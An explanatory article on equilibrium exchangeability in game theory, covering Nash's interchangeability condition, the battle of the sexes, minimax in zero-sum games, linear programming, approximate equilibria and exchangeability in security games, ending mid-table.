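# Equilibrium selection and exchangeability: when strategies from different equilibria fit together

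## What it means for equilibria to be exchangeable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. Many games have several, so players who choose separately may pick strategies from different equilibria. The equilibria are exchangeable if every such combination is also an equilibrium. In other games, the combination can leave everyone worse off than any equilibrium would, so the players need a way to settle on the same one. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

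### Strategies, best replies and equilibrium

A game has players, actions for each player to choose from, and payoffs, which are numbers expressing how much each player values each outcome. In *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) discussed a small game they called the battle of the sexes. A man and a woman must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to spend the evening at a prize fight or at the ballet. He prefers the fight and she prefers the ballet, but both care more about going out together than about where they go. In the payoff table, the man chooses the row, the woman chooses the column, and his payoff is listed first in each cell.

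| | Woman: fight | Woman: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Man: fight | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Man: ballet | −1, −1 | 1, 2 |

A pure strategy is a single action, such as going to the fight. A mixed strategy is a choice among a player's actions with fixed probabilities, such as the fight with probability 3/5 and the ballet with probability 2/5. Players mix independently, and the theory assumes that they care about their expected payoff, the average of their payoffs in the cells weighted by each cell's probability. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible expected payoff against the other players' given strategies, and a profile is an equilibrium when every strategy in it is a best reply to the rest.

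If the woman goes to the fight, the man does best to go too, since he gets 2 rather than −1. If he goes to the fight, she also does best to go, since she gets 1 rather than −1. Both going to the fight is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both going to the ballet. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. Against the woman's mixture, the man expects 2/5 × 2 − 3/5 × 1 = 1/5 from the fight and −2/5 + 3/5 = 1/5 from the ballet, so he is indifferent between the two actions and any mixture of them. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) proves the general rule that a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every action it plays with positive probability is itself a best reply. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so it can reach the maximum only if no weight falls on an inferior action.

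Suppose that each player picks an equilibrium strategy, meaning one that the player uses in at least one equilibrium. Each has three such strategies, which are the fight, the ballet and the mixture, so there are nine possible profiles. Three are the equilibria just described. The other six are recombined profiles, whose strategies come from different equilibria, and none of them is an equilibrium. If the man picks the fight and the woman picks the ballet, both get −1, the lowest payoff in the table. If he picks the fight and she picks her mixture, his choice is a best reply to hers, but she would do better to go to the fight for certain. Thinking harder does not help them. As Luce and Raiffa observed, the man might decide to give in and go to the ballet, but the woman can reason in the same way, and then they miss each other, as they would if both had insisted.

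### Nash's condition

Nash stated precisely what would have to hold for this trouble never to arise. Write s and t for strategy profiles, rᵢ for a strategy of player i, and (s; rᵢ) for the profile in which player i uses rᵢ while everyone else does as in s. Let E be the set of all equilibria of the game. The condition is:

if (t; rᵢ) ∈ E and s ∈ E, then (s; rᵢ) ∈ E, for every player i.

Equilibria are exchangeable if replacing a player's strategy in any equilibrium with the strategy that player uses in any other equilibrium always produces an equilibrium. Nash called this the interchangeability condition. With two players, it reduces to the condition given in *Equilibria Interchangeability in Cellular Games* (Naumov and Protzman, 2014): if (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are equilibria, then so are (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁).

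Nash calls a game "solvable" if its equilibria satisfy the condition, and its solution is the whole set E. The battle of the sexes is unsolvable in this sense, even though its three equilibria are easy to compute. A game with only one equilibrium is trivially solvable, since there is nothing to recombine.

Nash (1950) explained why he tied the word "solution" to exchangeability in *Non-Cooperative Games*, the doctoral thesis that grew into the article of the same title. He asked how one could rationally predict what rational people would do in a game that they play only once. Such a prediction should be unique, the players should be able to work it out for themselves, and knowing it should not give any of them a reason to act against it. For a solvable game, the prediction is a separate set of strategies for each position, and the average behaviour of rational people in position i would be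 some strategy from the i-th set. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist Eric van Damme pointed out that this argument relies on uniqueness, which makes games with several equilibria a problem for it. Exchangeability removes much of that problem, because a player can choose from their own set without knowing what the others have chosen from theirs.

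For unsolvable games, Nash defined a weaker object, the sub-solution. It is a set of equilibria that satisfies the interchangeability condition and is not contained in any larger set of equilibria that does. Every game has at least one sub-solution, and a game is solvable exactly when it has only one. The battle of the sexes has three, each consisting of a single equilibrium. In his thesis, Nash described a sub-solution as a set of mutually compatible equilibria. He added that there are sometimes good heuristic reasons for narrowing the equilibria of an unsolvable game to those in one sub-solution, which then takes the place of the missing solution.

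Later authors speak of maximal Nash subsets instead. A two-player game is *nondegenerate* if no strategy that mixes k actions has more than k actions as best replies to it. According to *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018), every maximal Nash subset of such a game is a single equilibrium, so a nondegenerate two-player game with more than one equilibrium is never solvable. Since von Stengel describes nondegeneracy as the typical case, exchangeability among several equilibria needs some special feature of the payoffs, such as ties or a strict opposition of interests that itself produces ties.

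### Why an exchangeable set is a product

Nash's condition concerns one replacement at a time, but players who choose separately may all draw on different equilibria at once. Nash's Theorem 3 covers this case. Let Sᵢ be the set of strategies that player i uses somewhere in a given sub-solution. By the theorem, the sub-solution is the product S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, so it contains every profile (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) in which each sᵢ comes from Sᵢ.

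The proof replaces one player's strategy at a time. Let s₁, …, sₙ be any strategies from S₁, …, Sₙ. By the definition of S₁, the sub-solution contains some equilibrium t in which player 1 uses s₁. We replace player 2's strategy in t with s₂. Since player 2 uses s₂ in some member of the sub-solution, the condition implies that the new profile is also a member. We then do the same for each remaining player. After n − 1 replacements, every player uses the chosen strategy, and the resulting profile is still in the sub-solution. The players in a solvable game therefore need no common plan, because n separate lists of strategies describe all the equilibria, and any combination of one strategy from each list is an equilibrium.

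Naumov and Protzman study a weaker condition for games with more than two players. Two players are interchangeable if, for any two equilibria, some equilibrium has one player acting as in the first and the other as in the second. The remaining players may adjust. Their simplest illustration is an endless row of players who each choose 0, 1 or 2, where 0 counts as the number after 2. A player earns a reward for choosing the same number as the left-hand neighbour or the number after it. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 2. In equilibrium, a player at 0 cannot have a right-hand neighbour at 2, but the player two places to the right can be at 2 if the player in between moves to 1. Naumov and Protzman also construct games in which a player is interchangeable with everyone in an arbitrarily large neighbourhood but not with someone further away. Nash's stronger condition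 is the relevant one for people who choose independently, because the players in between don't know that they need to adjust.

Theorem 4 in Nash's article adds that each set Sᵢ is convex: if it contains two strategies, it also contains every mixture of them. Suppose that xᵢ and yᵢ both belong to Sᵢ, and let zᵢ be the strategy of using each with probability 1/2. Take any profile t in the sub-solution. By exchangeability (t; xᵢ) and (t; yᵢ) are both equilibria, so another player j cannot gain in either of them by switching to some strategy rⱼ. With pⱼ for player j's expected payoff,

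pⱼ(t; xᵢ) ≥ pⱼ(t; xᵢ; rⱼ) and pⱼ(t; yᵢ) ≥ pⱼ(t; yᵢ; rⱼ).

Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives pⱼ(t; zᵢ) ≥ pⱼ(t; zᵢ; rⱼ), and player j has no reason to switch. Player i has no reason to switch either, because xᵢ and yᵢ are both best replies to the other players' strategies in t, and a mixture of best replies is a best reply. So (t; zᵢ) is an equilibrium for every t in the sub-solution. Adding all these profiles to the sub-solution would keep it exchangeable, and it is already as large as possible, so it must already contain them. The same argument works for mixtures of xᵢ and yᵢ in any other proportion.

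The key step uses the same t with both xᵢ and yᵢ. In the battle of the sexes, no such t exists for the man's two pure strategies, because no single strategy of the woman forms an equilibrium with both.

Theorem 5 further shows that in a solvable game, the set Sⱼ of player j's equilibrium strategies is a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions. For a fixed equilibrium t, a strategy of player j belongs to Sⱼ exactly when putting it into t leaves no player with a better action. Because t is fixed, this condition is a finite list of linear inequalities in player j's probabilities. Sⱼ therefore has finitely many corners, and every equilibrium strategy of player j is a mixture of the corner strategies.

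### Exchangeable, payoff-equivalent, convex

Luce and Raiffa distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. They call two equilibria "equivalent" if each player gets the same payoff in both, and "interchangeable" if the two profiles that recombine their strategies are also equilibria. A game in which every two equilibria are interchangeable is "solvable in the sense of Nash". In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria have both properties. In other games they can have one without the other, and the fourth example in Nash's article is a clear case.

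| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player gets 1 if the column player chooses α and 0 otherwise, and the column player's payoff likewise depends only on the row player's choice. Neither player can affect their own payoff, so every strategy is a best reply to every strategy of the other player, and every profile, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium. The equilibria are therefore exchangeable, since combining strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium. Yet each player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, and Nash called these limits the "lower value" and "upper value" of the game for each player.

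Both players would like to reach (a, α), but neither has any reason of their own to help bring it about. Luce and Raiffa called a game of the same kind "particularly frustrating", and suggested that its players should consider what they would agree on if they could talk. They also proposed a stricter notion of solution, which excludes any profile if some other profile is better for every player. At least one equilibrium must remain, and all those that remain must be interchangeable and equivalent. Nash's fourth example fails this test because (b, α) and (a, β) both remain, since no profile is better for both players than either of them, and their payoffs differ.

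Nash wrote that a game's solution, when it exists, is unique. Rasmusen (2001), in reading notes on the article, asked how that could be true of this example, in which every profile is an equilibrium. He guessed that Nash meant one can tell each player what to play, and he thought the literal reading, that a game has only one set of all its equilibria, was too trivial. But the literal reading makes good sense in context, because Nash was contrasting solutions with sub-solutions, of which a game may have several.

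Nash also listed this game as *strongly* solvable, which means that if a player swaps an equilibrium strategy for any other strategy with the same payoff, the result is another equilibrium. Ordinary solvability does not guarantee this. In Nash's first example the payoffs are (5, −3) at aα, (−4, 4) at aβ, (−5, 5) at bα and (3, −4) at bβ. In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses a with probability 9/16 and the column player chooses α with probability 7/17. Against that column strategy the row player gets −5/17 from a, from b and from any mixture, but any mixture other than 9/16 and 7/16 would give the column player a reason to change. Exchangeability therefore applies to equilibrium strategies, but not to every best reply to an equilibrium.

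Equilibria can also have equal payoffs without being exchangeable. Suppose two players each get 1 unless the row player chooses b and the column player chooses β, in which case both get 0. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when at least one player plays their first action, a or α, for certain, and every equilibrium gives each player 1. But (b, α) and (a, β) are both equilibria, and combining the row player's strategy from the first with the column player's from the second gives (b, β), which is not an equilibrium. The game has two sub-solutions, one in which the row player plays a and the column player plays any strategy, and one in which the column player plays α and the row player plays any strategy. They overlap at (a, α).

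The average of two equilibria is the profile in which every player mixes their own two strategies in the same proportion. A set of equilibria is convex if it contains every average of any two of its members. By Theorems 3 and 4, the equilibria of a solvable game form a convex set, and with two players the converse also holds. For smaller collections of equilibria, neither convexity nor closure under recombination implies the other. In Nash's fourth example, the four pure profiles are closed under recombination but include none of their averages. The profiles (a, α) and (b, β), together with their averages, form a convex set that does not contain the recombined profile (a, β).

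Averaging equilibria is different from recombining them, but averaging each player's strategies also gives weight to the recombined pairs. In the battle of the sexes, the equal-parts average of the two pure equilibria has the man and the woman each toss a separate fair coin. All four outcomes are then equally likely, including the two in which they go to different events, and each player expects only 1/4. This average is not an equilibrium, because against the woman's coin toss the man expects 1/2 from the fight and 0 from the ballet, so he would always choose the fight. If they instead share one coin, with heads sending both to the fight and tails sending both to the ballet, each expects 3/2. Luce and Raiffa noted that no pair of independent strategies can give them both that much.

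## Two-player zero-sum games: any two equilibrium strategies fit

A two-player game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do. Nash noted that every such game is solvable in his sense, so its equilibria are exchangeable, however many it has. Players who choose separately therefore avoid the trouble that the man and the woman face in the battle of the sexes. A payoff table for a zero-sum game needs to list only the row player's payoffs, because the column player's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

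### Matching pennies with the option of sitting out

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Brandt, Brill and Suksompong (2014), in *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem*, give the example of a version in which either player may also sit out, in which case nobody wins anything.

| | Heads | Tails | Out |
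|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let the row player show heads with probability p, show tails with probability q, and sit out the rest of the time. The row player then expects p − q if the column player shows heads, q − p if the column player shows tails, and 0 if the column player sits out. If p and q differ, the column player can win the difference on average by playing a best reply. The row player would then do better to sit out, so p and q must be equal in any equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the column player must also show heads and tails equally often.

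Conversely, suppose that both players give heads and tails equal probability. Each player then expects 0 from every action, so neither can gain by switching, and the profile is an equilibrium. A player's equilibrium strategies are therefore exactly the mixtures (t, t, 1 − 2t), with t anywhere from 0 to 1/2. At t = 0 the player always sits out, and at t = 1/2 the player always plays, choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Any of these mixtures for the row player forms an equilibrium with any of them for the column player.

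As in Nash's first example, not every best reply to an equilibrium strategy forms an equilibrium with it. Always showing heads is a best reply to a column player who sits out, but the column player could then win 1 by showing tails. Nash remarked that a two-player zero-sum game can be strongly solvable only if it has an equilibrium in pure strategies. This game has one, in which both players sit out, but it is still not strongly solvable.

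### The minimax theorem and the value of a game

A max-min strategy maximizes a player's worst possible expected payoff. In the pennies game, a player who always shows heads might lose 1, while a player who sits out or tosses a fair coin cannot lose on average. Raghavan's survey chapter, *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, has an example where the best guarantee is less obvious. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other guesses until right, hearing after each wrong guess whether it was too high or too low, and pays the picker 1 for every guess. The guesser has five sensible plans, and the table gives the number of guesses each plan takes.

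| Card picked | Guess 1, 2, 3 | Guess 1, 3, 2 | Guess 2, then use the hint | Guess 3, 1, 2 | Guess 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With pure strategies, the picker can guarantee a payment of only 1, since the first guess may be right. The guesser can guarantee paying no more than 2 by starting with card 2. Mixed strategies close this gap. If the picker chooses the cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, the expected payment is at least 9/5 against every plan. If the guesser starts with card 2 with probability 3/5 and uses the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 with probability 1/5 each, the expected payment is exactly 9/5 whichever card the picker chose.

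The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, is that mixing closes the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write f(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y. Then

max over x of min over y of f(x, y) = min over y of max over x of f(x, y) = v.

The expression on the left is the highest expected payoff that the row player can guarantee, and the one in the middle is the lowest limit that the column player can put on the row player's expected payoff. Both equal v, the *value* of the game, which is 9/5 in the card game and 0 in the pennies game. A strategy that holds the row player to at most v guarantees the column player at least −v, so it is also a max-min strategy. Many authors call it a min-max strategy because they describe it in terms of the row player's payoff.

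Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains the theorem by asking whether it is better to choose first or second. The second player can adapt to the first player's mixed strategy, so going first can't help and might hurt. According to the theorem, the order makes no difference if both play optimally. A player can therefore announce the probabilities in advance without being worse off, as long as the action drawn from them stays secret.

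The theorem follows in a few lines from Nash's result that every finite game has an equilibrium. The row player can never guarantee more than the column player can limit them to, so the left side is at most the middle. Let (x\*, y\*) be any equilibrium. Since y\* is a best reply to x\*, the column player cannot push the row player below f(x\*, y\*), so x\* guarantees that amount. Since x\* is a best reply to y\*, the row player cannot get more than f(x\*, y\*) against y\*. The guarantee is therefore at least f(x\*, y\*) and the limit is at most that, so both equal f(x\*, y\*). *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash's first announcement of the existence result, describes the minimax theorem and the existence of an equilibrium as equivalent in the two-player zero-sum case.

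### Why the equilibria are exchangeable

The proof of exchangeability shows first that all equilibria have the same payoffs, then that every equilibrium strategy is a max-min strategy, and finally that any two max-min strategies form an equilibrium.

Let (x, y) be an equilibrium. The row player could expect at least v by switching to a max-min strategy, so f(x, y) is at least v. The column player could hold the row player to at most v by switching strategies, so f(x, y) is also at most v. So f(x, y) = v at every equilibrium, which makes all equilibria payoff-equivalent. The row player gets v and the column player gets −v.

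In the equilibrium, y is a best reply to x, so v is the least the row player can expect from x against any strategy. No strategy guarantees more than v, so x is a max-min strategy. By the same argument, y is a max-min strategy for the column player, and the row player cannot expect more than v against it.

If x comes from one equilibrium and y′ from another, the row player earns exactly v when they are played together, because x guarantees at least v and y′ allows at most v. The row player cannot gain by leaving x, since no strategy earns more than v against y′. The column player cannot gain by leaving y′, since x earns at least v against every column strategy. So (x, y′) is an equilibrium. Roughgarden states the result as follows: a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if both are optimal in the sense of the minimax theorem.

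There is also a proof that never mentions the value. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) compares the payoffs of two equilibria (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) with those of the recombined profiles. Arranged as a chain, the comparisons are

f(x₁, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₁).

The row player would not switch from x₁ to x₂ against y₁, which gives the first inequality. The column player wants f to be small and would not switch from y₂ to y₁ against x₂, which gives the second. The other two follow by exchanging the equilibria. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Against y₂, the row player can get no more than f(x₂, y₂), and x₁ gives that payoff. Against x₁, the column player can make f no lower than f(x₁, y₁), and y₂ gives that value. Therefore (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium and, by the same argument,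 so is (x₂, y₁).

The inequalities can be linked because a single number f determines both players' payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, the man's inequalities would compare his payoffs and the woman's would compare hers, so they couldn't be linked. Some security games have exchangeable equilibria without being zero-sum. With three players, zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee exchangeability.

### What the guarantee is worth

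Since the equilibria are exchangeable, a player in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't need to know which one the opponent has in mind. The opponent doesn't even need to be playing an equilibrium strategy, because a max-min strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every strategy. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, choosing the fight is good for the man only if he is right about what the woman will do.

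An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, but it may earn less than the player could win against a particular opponent. Against someone who always shows heads in the pennies game, a player could win 1 every time by also showing heads, but every equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0. In the card game, if the guesser always tries 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the picker's equilibrium strategy earns 2 on average, a little more than the value of 9/5. Always picking card 3 would earn 3, but that is risky because a guesser who notices can start with card 3 and pay only 1.

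A player's equilibrium strategies can do equally well against an opponent's equilibrium strategy but differ against an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose the row player chooses top or bottom, the column player chooses left or right, and the row player gets 1 if the choices are bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is 0, and the column player's only equilibrium strategy is to choose left. Every strategy of the row player is an equilibrium strategy, since none can earn less than 0. But if the column player mistakenly chooses right, bottom earns 1 and top earns 0. A row player who thinks this mistake is possible has a good reason to prefer bottom, even though exchangeability is no reason to prefer either.

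The guarantee is also only about averages. A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies may well lose a single round. Brandt and colleagues cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that if people play a game only once, it is unclear why they should care about the expected payoff. The minimax theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because it is stated in terms of expected payoffs.

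Brandt and colleagues proved that a form of exchangeability holds even without mixed strategies. Their result concerns the *weak saddle*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s. A weak saddle consists of a set of rows and a set of columns. For every row outside the set, some row inside does at least as well against each of the chosen columns, and the corresponding condition holds for columns. No smaller pair of sets may have these properties. One of their examples, a game with five actions for each player, has four weak saddles, which combine either rows 1 and 3 or rows 3 and 4 with either columns 1 and 3 or columns 3 and 5. They proved that in any zero-sum game, the row set of one weak saddle and the column set of another also form a weak saddle, and that the payoff tables within the saddles are identical except for the order of rows and columns. In the pennies game, the only weak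 saddle is for both players to sit out, so the concept excludes the equilibrium in which both toss a coin.

### Finding the strategies by linear programming

A linear program is a problem of making a weighted sum of some unknowns as large or small as possible, subject to conditions that are also linear. The row player's problem has this form. The unknowns are the probabilities xᵢ of the actions and a guaranteed amount g. If aᵢⱼ is the row player's payoff from row i against column j, the problem is:

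maximise g, subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ g for every column j, with xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

The linear program has one condition for each of the opponent's actions. Conditions for the opponent's mixed strategies would be redundant, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its actions. In the pennies game, the conditions are p − q ≥ g, q − p ≥ g and 0 ≥ g. Adding the first two gives 0 ≥ 2g, so the highest guarantee is 0, and the player reaches it exactly when p = q. The program's solutions are the same equilibrium strategies as before.

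The column player solves a matching problem, finding probabilities yⱼ and the smallest limit h such that Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ h for every row i. The two problems are duals, meaning each one's conditions correspond to the other's unknowns. By the duality theorem of linear programming, their best values are equal. This gives another proof of the minimax theorem, as von Stengel (2022) shows in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem. Dantzig's standard proof that the minimax theorem implies the duality theorem is incomplete, according to von Stengel, who gives a correct one.

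Neither player's problem contains the other player's probabilities, so each can solve their own separately, with different software and without comparing results. Their answers may well come from different equilibria, since, as Raghavan notes, optimal strategies are not unique in general. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner of the set of permitted solutions for as long as the objective improves. In the pennies game it might return either "always sit out" or "always toss a fair coin", while another method might stop somewhere between them. The players' strategies fit together whichever of these solutions each player gets. Both players must use the same payoffs, except that one may add a constant to every entry in the table, which changes the value of the game but not the optimal strategies.

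Linear programming is practical for large tables. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes the simplex method as still among the most widely used tools for logistical decisions, almost 80 years after its invention. A long-established method has a proven limit on its running time, but its number of arithmetic steps can grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that removes this dependence. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, also reports a fast algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, where chance partly determines the next position and both players can always see the current one.

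### Approximate equilibria

A table of every plan for a game such as poker would be enormous, and Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, note that linear programming can become impractical because of its running time or memory use. People then use methods that approach an equilibrium gradually, but *Online Learning* (2019) explains that these usually give only approximate solutions. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy.

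One family of methods has two simulated players face each other for many rounds and adjust as they go. A player's average regret is how much more they would have earned per round with the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players' average regret is at most ε, the averages of the strategies they used form a 2ε-equilibrium. Double oracle methods instead start with a few strategies for each player, approximately solve that small game, add best replies to the result, and repeat. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Papadaki, 2026) improves a method that combines the two approaches. It gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. In experiments on matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, this change, with a suitable discount on past results, substantially reduced how much an opponent could exploit after a limited number of rounds.

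Approximate equilibria from different methods, or from separate runs of one method, also fit together, though the errors can add up. Let L(x) be the least that the row player can expect from x, and let U(y) be the most that the row player can expect against y. In the profile (x, y), the row player can gain U(y) − f(x, y) by switching and the column player can gain f(x, y) − L(x). The sum of these two gains is U(y) − L(x), which Zhang and Sandholm call the Nash gap. The payoff f(x, y) has cancelled out, so the gap is the sum of two separate shortfalls:

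U(y) − L(x) = [v − L(x)] + [U(y) − v].

The difference v − L(x) is how far the guarantee of x falls short of the value. It depends only on x, and U(y) − v depends only on y. Neither difference can be negative, because no strategy guarantees its player more than the value.

Suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both ε-equilibria. In any profile, the two strategies' shortfalls add up to the total that the players could gain by switching. This total is at most 2ε in each ε-equilibrium, so none of the four strategies has a shortfall of more than 2ε. The shortfalls of x₁ and y₂ therefore add up to at most 4ε, so neither player can gain more than 4ε by switching from (x₁, y₂). With ε = 0, this is another proof that exact equilibria are exchangeable.

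A small game shows that the bound cannot be lowered.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 4 |

The profiles (top, left) and (middle, right) are both ε-equilibria with ε = 1. At (top, left), the row player could gain 1 by moving to middle, and the column player could gain 1 by moving to right. At (middle, right), the row player could gain 1 by moving to bottom, and the column player could gain 1 by moving to left. If the row player takes top from the first profile and the column player takes right from the second, the row player gets 0 but could have gotten 4 by playing bottom. The opposite recombination, (middle, left), is an exact equilibrium. A player can keep the loss small by computing their own strategy more accurately. If x has a shortfall of 0.01, it earns at least v − 0.01 on average, however accurately the opponent has computed their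 own strategy.

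## Guarding targets: a security game that is not zero-sum but still exchangeable

The police at an airport and a person planning to attack it have opposed aims, but their payoffs need not add up to zero. The attacker may care about publicity or the cost of the attack, which matter much less to the police. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves that the equilibria of games like this are still exchangeable.

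### One guard and two targets

In a security game, the defender assigns a limited number of guards to targets, and the attacker strikes one target. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard covers it. Covering that target must make the defender better off and the attacker worse off, but the two effects can differ in size. A guard may cover several targets, and there may be limits on which targets can be combined. For instance, an air marshal who covers an outbound flight must also cover a return flight.

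Suppose that the defender has one guard for two targets, a port and a station.

| | Port, guarded | Port, unguarded | Station, guarded | Station, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Attacker | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Let c be the probability that the guard is at the port. The attacker then expects 3 − 4c from striking the port and 2c − 1 from striking the station. If the port were the better target, the attacker would always strike there, so the guard would always be there, but then the attacker would do better at the station. The station can't be the better target either, for the same reason. In equilibrium the two targets must be equally attractive, so c = 2/3 and the attacker expects 1/3.

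The defender must also be willing to mix. Guarding the attacked site saves the defender 4 at the port and 1 at the station, so the two posts are equally useful only if the attacker strikes the port with probability 1/5 and the station with probability 4/5. The defender then loses 4/5 on average. Each player's payoffs therefore determine the other player's probabilities.

### From the security game to a zero-sum game and back

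To prove exchangeability, Korzhyk and colleagues pair each security game with a zero-sum game. They keep the attacker's payoffs and make the defender's payoffs the negatives of those. In the example, the defender now gets 1 if the attacker strikes a guarded target, −3 for an unguarded port and −1 for an unguarded station. The attacker is still indifferent between the targets when c = 2/3, so the defender's equilibrium strategy is the same. But guarding the target that is attacked now raises the defender's payoff by 4 at the port and 2 at the station, so the attacker has to strike the port with probability 1/3 instead of 1/5.

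The same kind of adjustment works for any number of targets. Let cᵢ be the probability that a guard covers target i, and aᵢ the probability that the attacker strikes it. Let Dᵢ be the amount that a guard at target i saves the defender if the attack comes there, and Aᵢ the amount that it costs the attacker. Both are positive. If the defender changes the coverage from c′ to c, the defender's expected payoff in the security game rises by

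Σᵢ aᵢ(cᵢ − c′ᵢ)Dᵢ.

In the zero-sum game, against an attacker who uses probabilities bᵢ, it rises by

Σᵢ bᵢ(cᵢ − c′ᵢ)Aᵢ.

The new probabilities are bᵢ = λaᵢDᵢ/Aᵢ, where λ is the positive number that makes them add up to 1. Then bᵢAᵢ = λaᵢDᵢ for every target, so the second sum is λ times the first. The defender therefore ranks all coverages the same way in both games, so a coverage is a best reply to a in the security game exactly when it is a best reply to b in the zero-sum game. In the example, multiplying 1/5 by 4/4 and 4/5 by 1/2 gives 1/5 and 2/5. With λ = 5/3, these become 1/3 and 2/3.

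The attacker has the same payoffs in both games, and a and b put positive probability on the same targets. A mixed strategy is a best reply when every action it uses is a best reply, so a is a best reply to c exactly when b is. Therefore (c, a) is an equilibrium of the security game exactly when (c, b) is an equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

Suppose (c, a) and (c′, a′) are both equilibria of the security game. Then (c, b) and (c′, b′) are equilibria of the zero-sum game, where b and b′ are the rescaled versions of a and a′. Zero-sum equilibria are exchangeable, so (c, b′) is also an equilibrium. Undoing the rescaling turns b′ back into a′, so (c, a′) is an equilibrium of the security game. The same steps show that (c′, a) is one. The proof doesn't depend on which targets a guard can cover together, so it applies to air marshals as well as to airport police.

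### Equal payoffs for the attacker only

The attacker's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium because it equals the attacker's value in the zero-sum game, which is the lowest payoff the defender can hold the attacker to. The defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly the coverages that hold the attacker to this value. The defender's payoff can vary between equilibria, as in another example by Korzhyk and colleagues with one guard and two targets.

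| | Target 1, guarded | Target 1, unguarded | Target 2, guarded | Target 2, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The defender's only equilibrium strategy is to keep the guard at target 1. The attacker then gets 1 from either target. If the attacker always strikes target 1, the defender gets 1. If the attacker strikes target 2 with probability 1/3, keeping the guard at target 1 is still a best response, because moving it would gain 2 with probability 1/3 and lose 1 with probability 2/3, which cancel out. But the defender's expected payoff falls to 2/3. As in Nash's fourth example, exchangeable equilibria can have different payoffs. The defender would prefer the attacker to always strike target 1 but can't make that happen.

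An equilibrium strategy in a security game also need not guarantee a player's equilibrium payoff, as it would in a zero-sum game. Korzhyk and colleagues consider one guard and three targets. The attacker gets 1 for striking an unguarded target and nothing for striking a guarded one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, and otherwise nothing. In equilibrium, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3, and the attacker strikes them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The defender's expected payoff is 6/11, but it would fall to 1/3 if the attacker always struck target 1. The defender could guarantee 6/11 by playing the max-min strategy, which guards the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. That is not an equilibrium strategy, because the attacker would always strike target 3, the least guarded, and the defender would then do better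 by always guarding it.

### If the attacker can watch first

Exchangeability settles which equilibrium strategy the defender should choose if the players move without seeing each other's choices. But an attacker may watch the guards for weeks and learn how often they cover each target. The defender is then effectively announcing a mixed strategy before the attacker chooses. This is called a Stackelberg game, and the defender's best announcement can differ from every equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a small general game.

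| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
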